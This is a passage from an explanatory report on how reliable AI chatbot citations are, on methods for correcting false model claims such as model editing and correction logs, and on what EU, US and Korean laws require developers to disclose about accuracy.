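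### Citations attached to the text

A model can generate a citation marker, such as a bracketed number, as it writes, or a separate program can look for a matching page after the text is finished. In the second case, the page can't have influenced the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) distinguishes a correct citation, where the page supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model used the page to produce the claim.

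One study examined how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, adds citation markers as it writes. The researchers asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones affected whether the model cited the document. Whether the model cited depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document, and less on the signals present as it wrote the answer. Strengthening the parts of the network involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. Citing and answering are therefore partly separate processes in this model, though larger models may work differently.

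A citation is faithful if the model used the cited page to produce its answer. This hardly matters to readers who open the page, because a reliable leaflet that gives a dose is good evidence for it whether or not the model used the leaflet. But readers who don't open the page are assuming that it kept the model from making a mistake, and it can't have done so if the model didn't use it.

### Matching training documents

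Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an answer with everything its model was trained on. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest of these models, the data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
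2. It keeps the most unusual stretches. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in each stretch (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) and picks the lowest products. The number it keeps is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, or about 23 stretches for an average answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and extracts from the same document.
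5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the question and answer, and highlights the matches.

This takes about 4.5 seconds because the software has sorted the training text in advance and can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found the same words in OLMo's training data. The user could open a matching document, read the surrounding text and usually find the original web address, which helps in judging the claim. But the match alone doesn't show that the claim is true. If a training page had given the year as 1972 and the model had repeated it, the match would have been just as exact. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

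A true statement in new wording may have no match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar problem with code. Renaming variables often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the true source of a longer passage first, because each new name interrupted the match. The method also requires the complete training data, which most leading developers keep private. The training-data summaries that some laws require are too general to replace the full data.

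### Whether cited pages exist

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited web addresses worked. If one didn't, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and counted the address as invented if there was none. Some of the addresses they counted as invented may have belonged to real pages that were never archived.

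Across ten systems from 2025 or earlier, 5% to 18% of cited web addresses didn't work, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. "Deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search assistants. Most of that difference came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3%, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. A more recent audit by Amani and colleagues used the same categories and found that only 1% to 2% were invented.

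When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a program that checks links, all three corrected their answers until fewer than 1% of the links were confirmed broken. The program doesn't check whether the linked page supports the claim, though. A user who finds a broken link at least knows that something may be wrong, and would lose that warning if the model replaced the link with a working but irrelevant one.

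### Whether cited pages support the claim

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 on unsolved biomedical research questions. Almost all the papers the models cited existed, but only 37% of the 4,649 real citations fully supported the claim beside them. Another 47% supported it partly, and 16% pointed to the wrong paper.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested public search assistants on 303 debate and expert questions and reported results as of August 27, 2025. A language model judged whether each page supported each statement.

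| System | Citations whose page supported the statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79% | 13% |
| YouChat deep research | 72% | 75% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62% | 90% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58% | 98% |
| Gemini deep research | 40% or 50% (the paper gives both) | 54% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31% | 59% |

The last column covers only statements the grader classified as relevant to the question, about one in eight for Copilot and Gemini. That may explain how most of Copilot's citations could be accurate while 90% of its relevant statements were unsupported. The grader's judgments correlated only moderately with people's (0.62), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

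Estimates of how often cited pages fail to support an AI's claims can differ widely, even for one product. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, examined the AI summaries above Google's results for trending searches from March 13 to April 21, 2026. The cited pages failed to support 11% of 98,020 claims, conflicting with 4% and not addressing 7%. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested the same feature on 3,611 health questions from September 16 to 18 and estimated that 43% of cited statements lacked support.

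Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their harder questions and different grading method help explain the gap. Difficulty probably explains only a little of it, because the support rate before correction was 52% for their simplest questions and 46% for the most complex. The grader clearly matters, since it accepted 54 of 100 sample statements while people accepted 67. Correcting for its strictness raised the overall support rate from 47% to 57%, with a range of 45% to 69%.

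Many factual statements in the health summaries had no citation. If these are included, a cited page supported only about 40% of the factual statements that could be assessed.

As with error rates, the denominator matters for figures on citation support, which can count whole responses or individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that 50% to 90% of responses from seven models weren't fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

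A claim can also be well supported by a source other than the one linked beside it. In the audit by Amani and colleagues, 30% to 46% of claims had support in the citation immediately after them. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% had support only in pages that the chatbot had fetched but not cited. Users who open the nearest link may find nothing relevant and reject a true claim.

### Support, truth and the quality of the page

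Claims that sources support seem more likely to be true. In the same audit, ChatGPT's claims scored 3.5 out of 5 for factuality when the adjacent citation supported them, and 2.8 when no fetched or cited page did. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well citations supported a summary and how accurate the summary was. But their accuracy score is a poor test of this, because 89% of the points lost were for omissions.

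A page can also support a false claim. A page that gives a Vietnamese commune's old province fully supports an outdated answer. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) points out that a source can be appropriate for one question but not another. For example, a page on adult doses is the wrong source for a question about a child.

Language models may have written some of the cited pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) looked for such pages in answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Detection software labelled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But if the page repeats another model's error, a citation to it will look like independent confirmation.

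Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sites Google cited was largely unrelated to whether their pages supported the claims, so users also need more than a respected website's name to judge a claim.

### What sources and explanations do to reliance

Good sources can reduce overreliance and underreliance at the same time. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the study that tested hedges, examined this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional model called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants could open them but were asked not to search elsewhere.

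| What people saw | Followed a right answer | Followed a wrong answer (overreliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People who saw only the answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. When people saw both sources and an explanation, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as people who saw only the answer.

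Sources helped both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so their benefit doesn't depend on how often it is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, sources would have raised the share of correct final answers from 63% to 69%. Explanations alone would have raised it to 72%, but mainly by making people accept more of a mostly accurate model's answers.

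Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When its answers came without explanations, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though they followed fewer wrong answers.

Contradictions in an explanation can help people notice an error. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People followed wrong answers with contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance on particular questions, so the questions may explain part of the difference. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether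 people would also reject a right answer because its explanation contradicted itself.

### How often people open sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and participants opened one in only 26% of the cases where they could. When the AI system, Theta, was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Careful people may have been more likely to open a source, so reading it may not explain the whole difference. Even those who opened a source got most of these questions wrong. The researchers had picked the three links at random from those Perplexity supplied, so some pages may not have contained the deciding fact.

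*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how irrelevant citations affect users' trust in an answer. The 303 participants asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations were either search results matching the answer or links taken at random from other people's questions.

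Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjusting for differences between participants, matching citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust. The effect of matching citations is well established, but a rough calculation from their published figures suggests that the effect of random ones could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues found better evidence that people respond to the appearance of a source. In their experiment, source icons that nobody could open produced some of the highest trust.

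People checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 10%. Checking meant hovering over the citation number to see the web address, so they would probably have read the cited pages even less often. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Noticing a bad citation didn't make people trust later answers less.

People look at sources more when checking is their main task, as it was in Do and Geyer's experiment, where more than half of those reading the plain text opened the Wikipedia page. They may look far less in everyday searches. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which Google's AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without increasing satisfaction.

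### Presentations that encourage checking

Quoting the relevant passage beside a claim saves the user from searching a long page for it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested a way to make such quotations easier to check. They asked 26 creative professionals to develop climate stories with an assistant that quoted from 162 documents. The assistant had two versions, both of which showed quotations and numbered links. In one version, software also compared each quotation with the source, underlined it in green, yellow or red according to how well the words matched, and took users to the exact passage when they clicked.

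With the underlining, participants moved the mouse over citations an average of 21 times, up from 3.5. Much of this increase may be because there was more to point at, since 95% of it involved the new underlines. Participants opened an average of 2.6 sources instead of 1.8, which could be due to chance, but they made significantly more visits of under 30 seconds. Quotations marked as doubtful attracted more attention than those marked in green.

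The software flagged 84 of 1,340 quotations, and the researchers found that 79 of these were fabricated, misattributed or paraphrased. They didn't review the unflagged quotations, so the number of errors the software missed is unknown. An exact quotation can also be out of context or fail to support the claim. Participants' trust rose from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7, but the study didn't measure whether they judged claims more accurately.

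Cautious wording may also prompt people to check citations. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) reports a pilot study in which the phrase "I'm not sure" raised the share of answers whose citations people checked from 30% to 70%. After checking, people accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. The study had only six participants, so it is mainly a reason to run a larger experiment. The compulsory button in the Penn State experiment is stronger evidence that a prompt to check can reduce trust in false advice.

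In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants opened sources slightly less often when there was an explanation (25% of the time compared with 28%), but the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. The researchers suggest putting sources above the explanation or highlighting them, though they didn't test these layouts.

### When a source helps users tell true claims from false ones

A source helps users tell true claims from false ones if they read it, or if the system has checked that it supports the claim and shows them the result. Otherwise, users see the same kind of citation beside true and false claims.

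In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 claims are false, a check counts as a loss of 1, and a missed error counts as a loss of 4. A user who knows only the overall accuracy checks nothing and loses 800. If the software attaches a citation to 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones, cited and uncited claims are both false 20% of the time, so the user still checks nothing and loses 800.

Now suppose the software attaches a citation only after checking that a page supports the claim, and 80% of true claims pass but only 20% of false ones do. Some false claims pass because the page is wrong or the check fails. Of the 680 cited claims, 40 are false (6%), and of the 320 uncited claims, 160 are false (50%). A user who checks only the uncited claims loses 320 for the checks and 40 × 4 = 160 for the false cited claims, a total of 480.

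Reading a few sources at random doesn't help this user. Opening 100 of the 1,000 would add 100 to the loss and catch about 20 errors, for a total loss of 820. But if a quoted passage halves the effort of each check and still reveals every error, checking all 1,000 claims reduces the total loss to 500. A quotation can therefore be worthwhile even if the system hasn't verified it, provided the user reads it and the source is reliable.

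Of the claims that pass the software's check, 6% are still false. For a dangerous drug, the threshold for checking a claim might be a 5% chance of error or lower, so the user should open the leaflet even for claims that passed.

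## Correction logs and notices of model changes

A user who checks a source and finds that a chatbot's claim is false can report the error, but the next person to ask may get the same claim. When a newspaper corrects an online article, everyone who opens the page afterwards sees the new version. A chatbot has no single stored text to correct, because the model generates a new answer for each user. Sometimes it makes the false claim only when the question is worded a certain way, and the error may return in the developer's next version.

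Intermittent errors are also hard to confirm. If a chatbot makes a false claim in one reply out of 20, someone who asks five times has a 77% chance of never seeing it. Even 100 correct replies in a row are consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. A developer can therefore report how often a claim appeared in testing, but can rarely prove that the model no longer makes it.

### What each repair leaves unfixed

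The most thorough repair is to correct the training data and train the model again. Developers train new models anyway, but a user who reports an error today may wait months for a corrected one. Retraining may also fail to fix the error. Deleting one outdated page leaves any copies on other sites, and Cheng and colleagues found that such copies are common in web data. If the model made the claim up, the training data has no wrong page to delete.

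Researchers have looked for ways to change single facts inside a finished model. Two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, find the part of the network that seems to retrieve facts about a subject and adjust its numbers until the model gives the new answer. Earlier studies reported success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) traced much of that success to lenient testing. The earlier studies fed the model the correct answer word by word as it wrote, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. They also cut off its output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any false statements that followed. When Yang and colleagues let Llama-2-7b-chat write normally, six editing methods corrected only 38.5% of its wrong answers on average.

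Rewording the question lowered the rate further for some methods. One question asks who Grete Stern was married to, and the reworded version asks who her spouse was. After editing with ROME, the model answered 58.5% of questions correctly in the wording used for the edit and 41.1% in new wording. When the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, average success across the methods and models fell to about 10%. A popular chatbot could easily need more than 1,000 corrections.

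Edits carry over better to related questions in newer chat models, which often work through a question in steps. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, planted false facts in four open models and asked questions that combined a planted fact with another one. After editing with ROME, Qwen3.5-9B scored 66 out of 100 for using the planted fact correctly, up from 6 before. Most answers got either full marks (57%) or none (24%).

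But the edits also changed the models' answers about other facts. When the three larger models completed plain text about a different fact about the same subject, they favoured the planted answer in 70% to 75% of cases after MEMIT's edits, compared with 2% to 6% before. Correcting a scientist's place of birth could thus lead a model to name the same city as her place of death.

Later training can undo an edit, too. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that further training on unrelated material removed some edits, and that it removed a larger share when more edits had been made. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts in GPT-2 XL survived further training less well than facts from the model's original training. These tests used small, old models, but they give developers good reason to retest an edit after every update.

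Other repairs change the software around the model rather than the model itself. For example, a filter checks the question or the reply and blocks certain content. A narrow filter misses the same claim when it is reworded or translated, while a broad one also blocks true statements.

Developers can also add facts to the hidden instructions that accompany each question. According to the instructions for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic suspended access to two other models on June 12, 2026, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. The instructions also include a note that these events came after the model's training data ended, and a prompt for the model to search for newer information when it can.

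Such a notice works as soon as the developer adds it, and if it is published, outsiders can check it for mistakes. But each added fact lengthens the input for every question, so this method suits a few important facts better than thousands of small ones. A product that another company builds on the same model may have different instructions. The model may also fail to apply the added facts, as many models did when Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the instructions.

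Retrieval, usually web search, can supply the right fact without changing the model, so the old error may return when the chatbot doesn't search or finds an outdated page.

### False claims about real people

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have false data about them corrected. The privacy group noyb has filed two complaints that test whether people can enforce this right when a chatbot gets facts about them wrong. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. The company said it could filter replies to prompts such as the person's name, but only by blocking all information about them. noyb asked the Austrian regulator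 to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, to make it disclose the data it held on the person, and to fine it.

The second complaint, which noyb (2025) filed in Norway, concerned a much more damaging falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third. These claims were false, but the answer included his real home town and the right number of sons. When he complained, OpenAI sent a template answer. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) until its answers about him were accurate.

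By then ChatGPT could search the web. Dawn (2025) reported that, according to noyb, ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer but the false information remained in the system. It is unclear what "remained" means here, because the story may never have existed as text in the training data, and a search result can keep a model from generating it without changing the model.

The Decoder couldn't reproduce the claim in ChatGPT or four other chatbots. The claim may have been rare or specific to an older version, so this doesn't show that the original report was wrong. noyb said that other accounts had also produced the claim, but hadn't shared evidence.

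In a separate case, which began when a Dutch user requested a copy of their data, OpenAI gave more detail about what it can do. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI said its training data had no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as a verified email address, but this wouldn't find every mention of someone. It also agreed to filter the user's verified personal data out of future training. Filtering might prevent a model from repeating a false statement that someone else had published, but it wouldn't stop the model from inventing one. Removing true information about a person might even lead the model to invent more.

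Ireland's regulator now has both noyb complaints. In late November 2026, noyb still listed the Holmen case as pending, with no new entry since June 2025. The birthday case was also pending in December 2025, when the latest entry in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* was from January 2025.

The regulator may first have to decide whether a false statement that a model generates about someone counts as personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented the story about Holmen as fact.

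### Published records of errors

Some developers publish dated corrections to their own documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a changelog covering four dates in February and March 2026. It gives the old and new values for each changed score, and sometimes the reason. The model's score with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, fell from 53.1% to 53.0% because better detection software found three more cases of cheating.

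A similar check lowered the best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a web-research test, from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic explained that it had rechecked only the best-scoring setup and had marked three answers wrong instead of rerunning the test. The changes are tiny, but readers can see exactly what happened. A similar note could have explained why GPT-6 Astra's published hallucination rate changed twice in two days.

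However, the changelog covers only errors in the card. A user who got a wrong dose from Opus 4.6 won't find it there.

OpenAI could build a log of false claims from the user-flagged conversations it uses to test new models, but its August 2026 card doesn't list the claims or identify which ones the new model still makes. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm from AI systems. They can keep a record of a serious case like Holmen's, but most false claims do no visible harm and never reach them.

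*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), the broadest survey of developers' records, scored nine developers on 29 questions about versions, release notes, the retirement of old models and safety tests. Scores averaged 44% of the maximum, and OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points. The survey didn't look for logs of factual errors, so it doesn't show whether any of the nine publishes one.

### Knowing when the model has changed

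A record of errors is useful only if readers can tell whether it applies to the model they are using. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave early evidence of how much a model can change while keeping the same name. The researchers asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Half the numbers were prime, so the June version got about half the answers right by calling nearly all 1,000 composite.

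The June version no longer worked through the problem in steps, despite being prompted to, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved from 50% to 76%. Programmers could choose either dated version, so the study doesn't show that OpenAI switched models secretly. But Chen and colleagues described the timing and effects of updates as opaque.

A model's behaviour can change considerably while its name stays the same. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026. On a set of difficult prompts about gore, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policy rose from 60% for the original version to 80% after the May update and 83% after the June one. That test doesn't measure factual accuracy.

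Abraham and Bucknall found that developers document launches more reliably than changes to existing models:

| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Offer programmers dated or numbered versions | 9 of 9 |
| Publish release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Document changes in how existing versions behave | 3 or 4 of 9 (the paper gives both) |
| List which dated version each general name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
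| Include chatbot updates in the changelog for programmers | 1 of 7 |
| Name the exact version behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |

One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence. The last two rows cover only developers that have both a chatbot and a service for programmers. Programmers can often choose a fixed version, but people using the chatbot can't find out exactly which version they are using. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months and listed all of them in its public notes.

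Outsiders can detect some changes that companies don't announce. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token from a model and checks whether the probabilities have shifted. The researchers monitored 189 connections to models at ten companies every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models whose weights anyone can download. Two companies declined to give details, and one of them said it made changes regularly. The method costs an estimated 14 cents a year in tokens, but it can't show whether a change made the model's factual answers better or worse.

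A correction may also reach some products but not others. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service for programmers on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's service listed it until September 10. So someone who read that Anthropic had replaced a faulty model could still be using it through another company.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log every change to a model and to its hidden instructions, filters, search tools and routing (the software that chooses which model answers). Such a log would help researchers and programmers, but most users would need something shorter beside the chat. In the earlier example of a developer whose model improved on doses, a useful notice would be "A new model has been answering since February 3. In our tests it got 85% of dose claims right, up from 65%." Users couldn't judge from the new model's name alone whether to check fewer doses.

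### A specimen log entry

An entry should let another person repeat the test. This **invented** specimen for an imaginary chatbot uses the kind of outdated answer that Phan and Nguyen found:

| INVENTED EXAMPLE | Entry 412 |
|---|---|
| False claim | Communes in Vietnam's former Bac Giang province are still in Bac Giang. They have been in Bac Ninh since July 1, 2025. |
| Report and confirmation | A user reported it on January 11, 2027. Staff confirmed it against the official table on January 14. |
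| Wordings tested | 20 questions without a date and 20 with one, asked 10 times each |
| Wrong answers before repair | 164 of 200 without a date (82%), 18 of 200 with one (9%) |
| Versions affected | App versions of November 3 and January 5. Staff didn't test older versions. |
| Repair | January 20: a new instruction to search before answering questions about Vietnamese addresses. The model itself is unchanged. |
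| Retest with 40 new wordings | January 21: 12 of 200 wrong without a date (6%), 2 of 200 with one (1%) |
| Side effects | Wrong answers about 100 communes whose province hadn't changed rose from 2 to 5. |
| Still unfixed | Other companies' products lack the new instruction. Staff will retest each new model. |

The developer would have found an error rate of only 9% if it had used dated questions alone. The retest uses new wordings because a repair may work only for the questions staff already had. Testing unchanged communes shows whether the repair has made correct answers wrong, as adding dates and reasoning did for two models in Phan and Nguyen's study.

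Privacy limits what a log can include. An entry that repeated the story about Holmen in full would spread it further. For false claims about private individuals, a developer could publish the type of error, the dates and the test results without the person's name or the details of the claim.

### What users could learn from a log

A log of selected errors can badly mislead readers about how often a model is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about drug doses, 10% of them wrong, and 10,000 about local history, 30% of them wrong. Users report 5% of the dose errors, because these matter to them, and 0.5% of the history errors. The log then has 50 entries about doses and 15 about history, and a reader would conclude that the model is worse at doses. A developer that looks hard for errors will also have a longer log than one that ignores them. OpenAI warns that its flagged conversations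 don't show ChatGPT's normal error rate, and the same warning would apply to such a log.

A claim's absence from a correction log is very weak evidence that the claim is true. If 20% of a model's claims are false and the log covers one false claim in 1,000, a claim that isn't in the log still has a 19.98% chance of being false. A log therefore has to appear alongside an error rate from a random sample of questions, which would also correct any false impression from the log that the model is weaker on one subject, such as doses, than on another.

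The log is better suited to warning people about particular claims. Few users would search it before accepting an answer, but software could check replies against it and attach a note when one matches an entry. A chatbot company can also find saved conversations containing the false claim and add a correction to them, an option newspapers usually lack. Holmen's conversation still existed when noyb filed the complaint, even though the chatbot's newer replies had changed.

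Reading about past errors may not make people better at judging new claims. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students learned from feedback how far to trust a model overall, but not which of its claims to doubt. A correction log would probably have less effect, because it describes mistakes in answers to other people's questions.

A log of a model's errors could help users judge its future answers if the errors have a recognisable pattern, such as outdated addresses in answers to questions that don't specify a date. Research on newspaper corrections would apply only partly to such logs. A correction lets readers replace one false statement with the right one. It might also make them trust the newspaper less for making mistakes, or more for admitting them, but neither reaction would help them judge which future articles are accurate.

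Researchers could test the effect of correction logs directly by giving each person a log, the model's error rate for each topic, both or neither, and then asking how likely each of several new claims is to be true. Only some of the claims should resemble the logged errors, and both kinds of claim should include true and false examples. If people learned the pattern of errors from the log, they would become more doubtful of the false claims that fit it, and their belief in the unrelated claims would stay the same. If their belief in all the claims fell equally, the log would have worked like a general warning.

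## What laws and public bodies require to be disclosed

The European Union's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the main American disclosure rules all require developers to publish or hand over information about their AI systems, but none requires them to tell ordinary chatbot users how often the chatbot's factual claims are wrong. The closest requirement is the AI Act's duty to state accuracy, which covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk and won't start until December 2027.

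| Rule | Who must disclose what | To whom | From | Would an ordinary user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Makers of high-risk systems: expected accuracy and how they measured it | Organisations and professionals using the system | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for regulated products | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Makers of chatbots: that the user is dealing with an AI | The user | August 2, 2026 | Yes, unless it is obvious |
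| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | Developers of general-purpose models: technical documentation | Authorities on request, and companies building on the model | August 2, 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | The same developers: a summary of training data | The public | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for older models | Only by looking for it |
| California, AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI: a summary of training data | The public | January 1, 2026 | Only by looking for it |
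| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models: a report on each new model | The public | January 1, 2026 | Only by looking for it |
| US federal purchasing memo M-26-04 | Sellers of language models: a model or system card and user guides | Federal agencies | Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to adopt it | No, though agency staff may see the guides |
| US health-software rule HTI-1 | Makers of certified health-record software: how they tested predictive tools | Clinicians | January 1, 2025; the government proposed removing it that December | No |
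| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Providers of generative AI: that the service uses AI | The user | January 22, 2026 | Yes |

### Accuracy figures for high-risk systems

The AI Act counts a system as high-risk if it forms part of certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, or if its maker intends it for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, credit scoring or helping judges research facts and law. *Article 13*, whose official text is on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that state the expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

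This could be very useful for software that calculates drug doses. Barbonus and colleagues found that chatbots' dosing answers got worse as patients' kidney function declined, and a maker who knew of a similar weakness would have to include it in the instructions. But the Act doesn't specify how to count errors or which test to use. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, makers must declare "the relevant accuracy metrics", and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. One maker could therefore report errors per claim and another errors per answer, and both might comply. *Recital 74* of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, urges makers to avoid misleading statements about accuracy, but a recital explains a law and creates no duty of its own.

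The instructions go to "deployers". The Act's definition of the term, as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, excludes anyone using a system for "a personal non-professional activity". A hospital or a self-employed lawyer can therefore be a deployer, but someone at home asking about their own medicine can't. Deployers must also tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them, but they only have to disclose that the system played a part, not how often it is wrong.

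These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A court could therefore use a legal research assistant released in 2026 for almost four years before its maker had to declare how accurate it is.

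A general chatbot normally falls outside the high-risk category because its developer doesn't intend it for any of the listed uses, even if millions of people ask it about drug doses. A practical reason for treating it differently from a dosing tool is that the tool has one task, so "the level of accuracy" has a fairly definite meaning, while a chatbot's accuracy depends on what people ask. Requiring a single overall figure for a chatbot probably wouldn't help users choose which answers to check. A workable duty would have to name subjects, such as medicine or tax, and require developers to measure accuracy on a random sample of real questions from each.

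### Notice that the user is dealing with an AI

People who talk to a chatbot in the EU have a right to one disclosure, which is that they are talking to an AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, makers must ensure that users know this by the time the interaction begins. The duty doesn't apply where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, so it matters more for an airline's customer-service chat than for ChatGPT.

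The notice is the same for true and false claims, and it probably adds little to what most users know. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, nearly everyone who talked to a model guessed that it was a machine, and many followed its wrong advice anyway.

Article 50 also requires makers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video, as far as technically feasible. Makers of systems that were on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply. Readers won't notice the marks, but a search engine might be able to use them. Language models wrote some of the pages that chatbots cite, and a chatbot that could detect this might look for a more independent source or warn the user. A mark doesn't indicate whether the text is true, and text from before the deadline or from a maker who ignores the rule won't have one.

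Publishers who use AI to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that use, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception fits the rule's purpose fairly well, because readers have less need to know how a text was written if an editor has checked it. But the Act doesn't say how thorough the review must be.

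### Documentation that users don't receive

*Article 53*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots, to document how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. This covers much of what a careful user would want to know. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the documentation. Developers must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.

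The voluntary code of practice for these developers shows how little of this is for the public. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which is part of the code, marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model, and has no column for users. Developers who sign the code must publish contact details, but according to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, these are for the AI Office and those companies to request documents. Authorities must keep what they receive confidential where the Act requires it, so they could learn that a model is unreliable on drug doses and not be free to publish the developer's figures.

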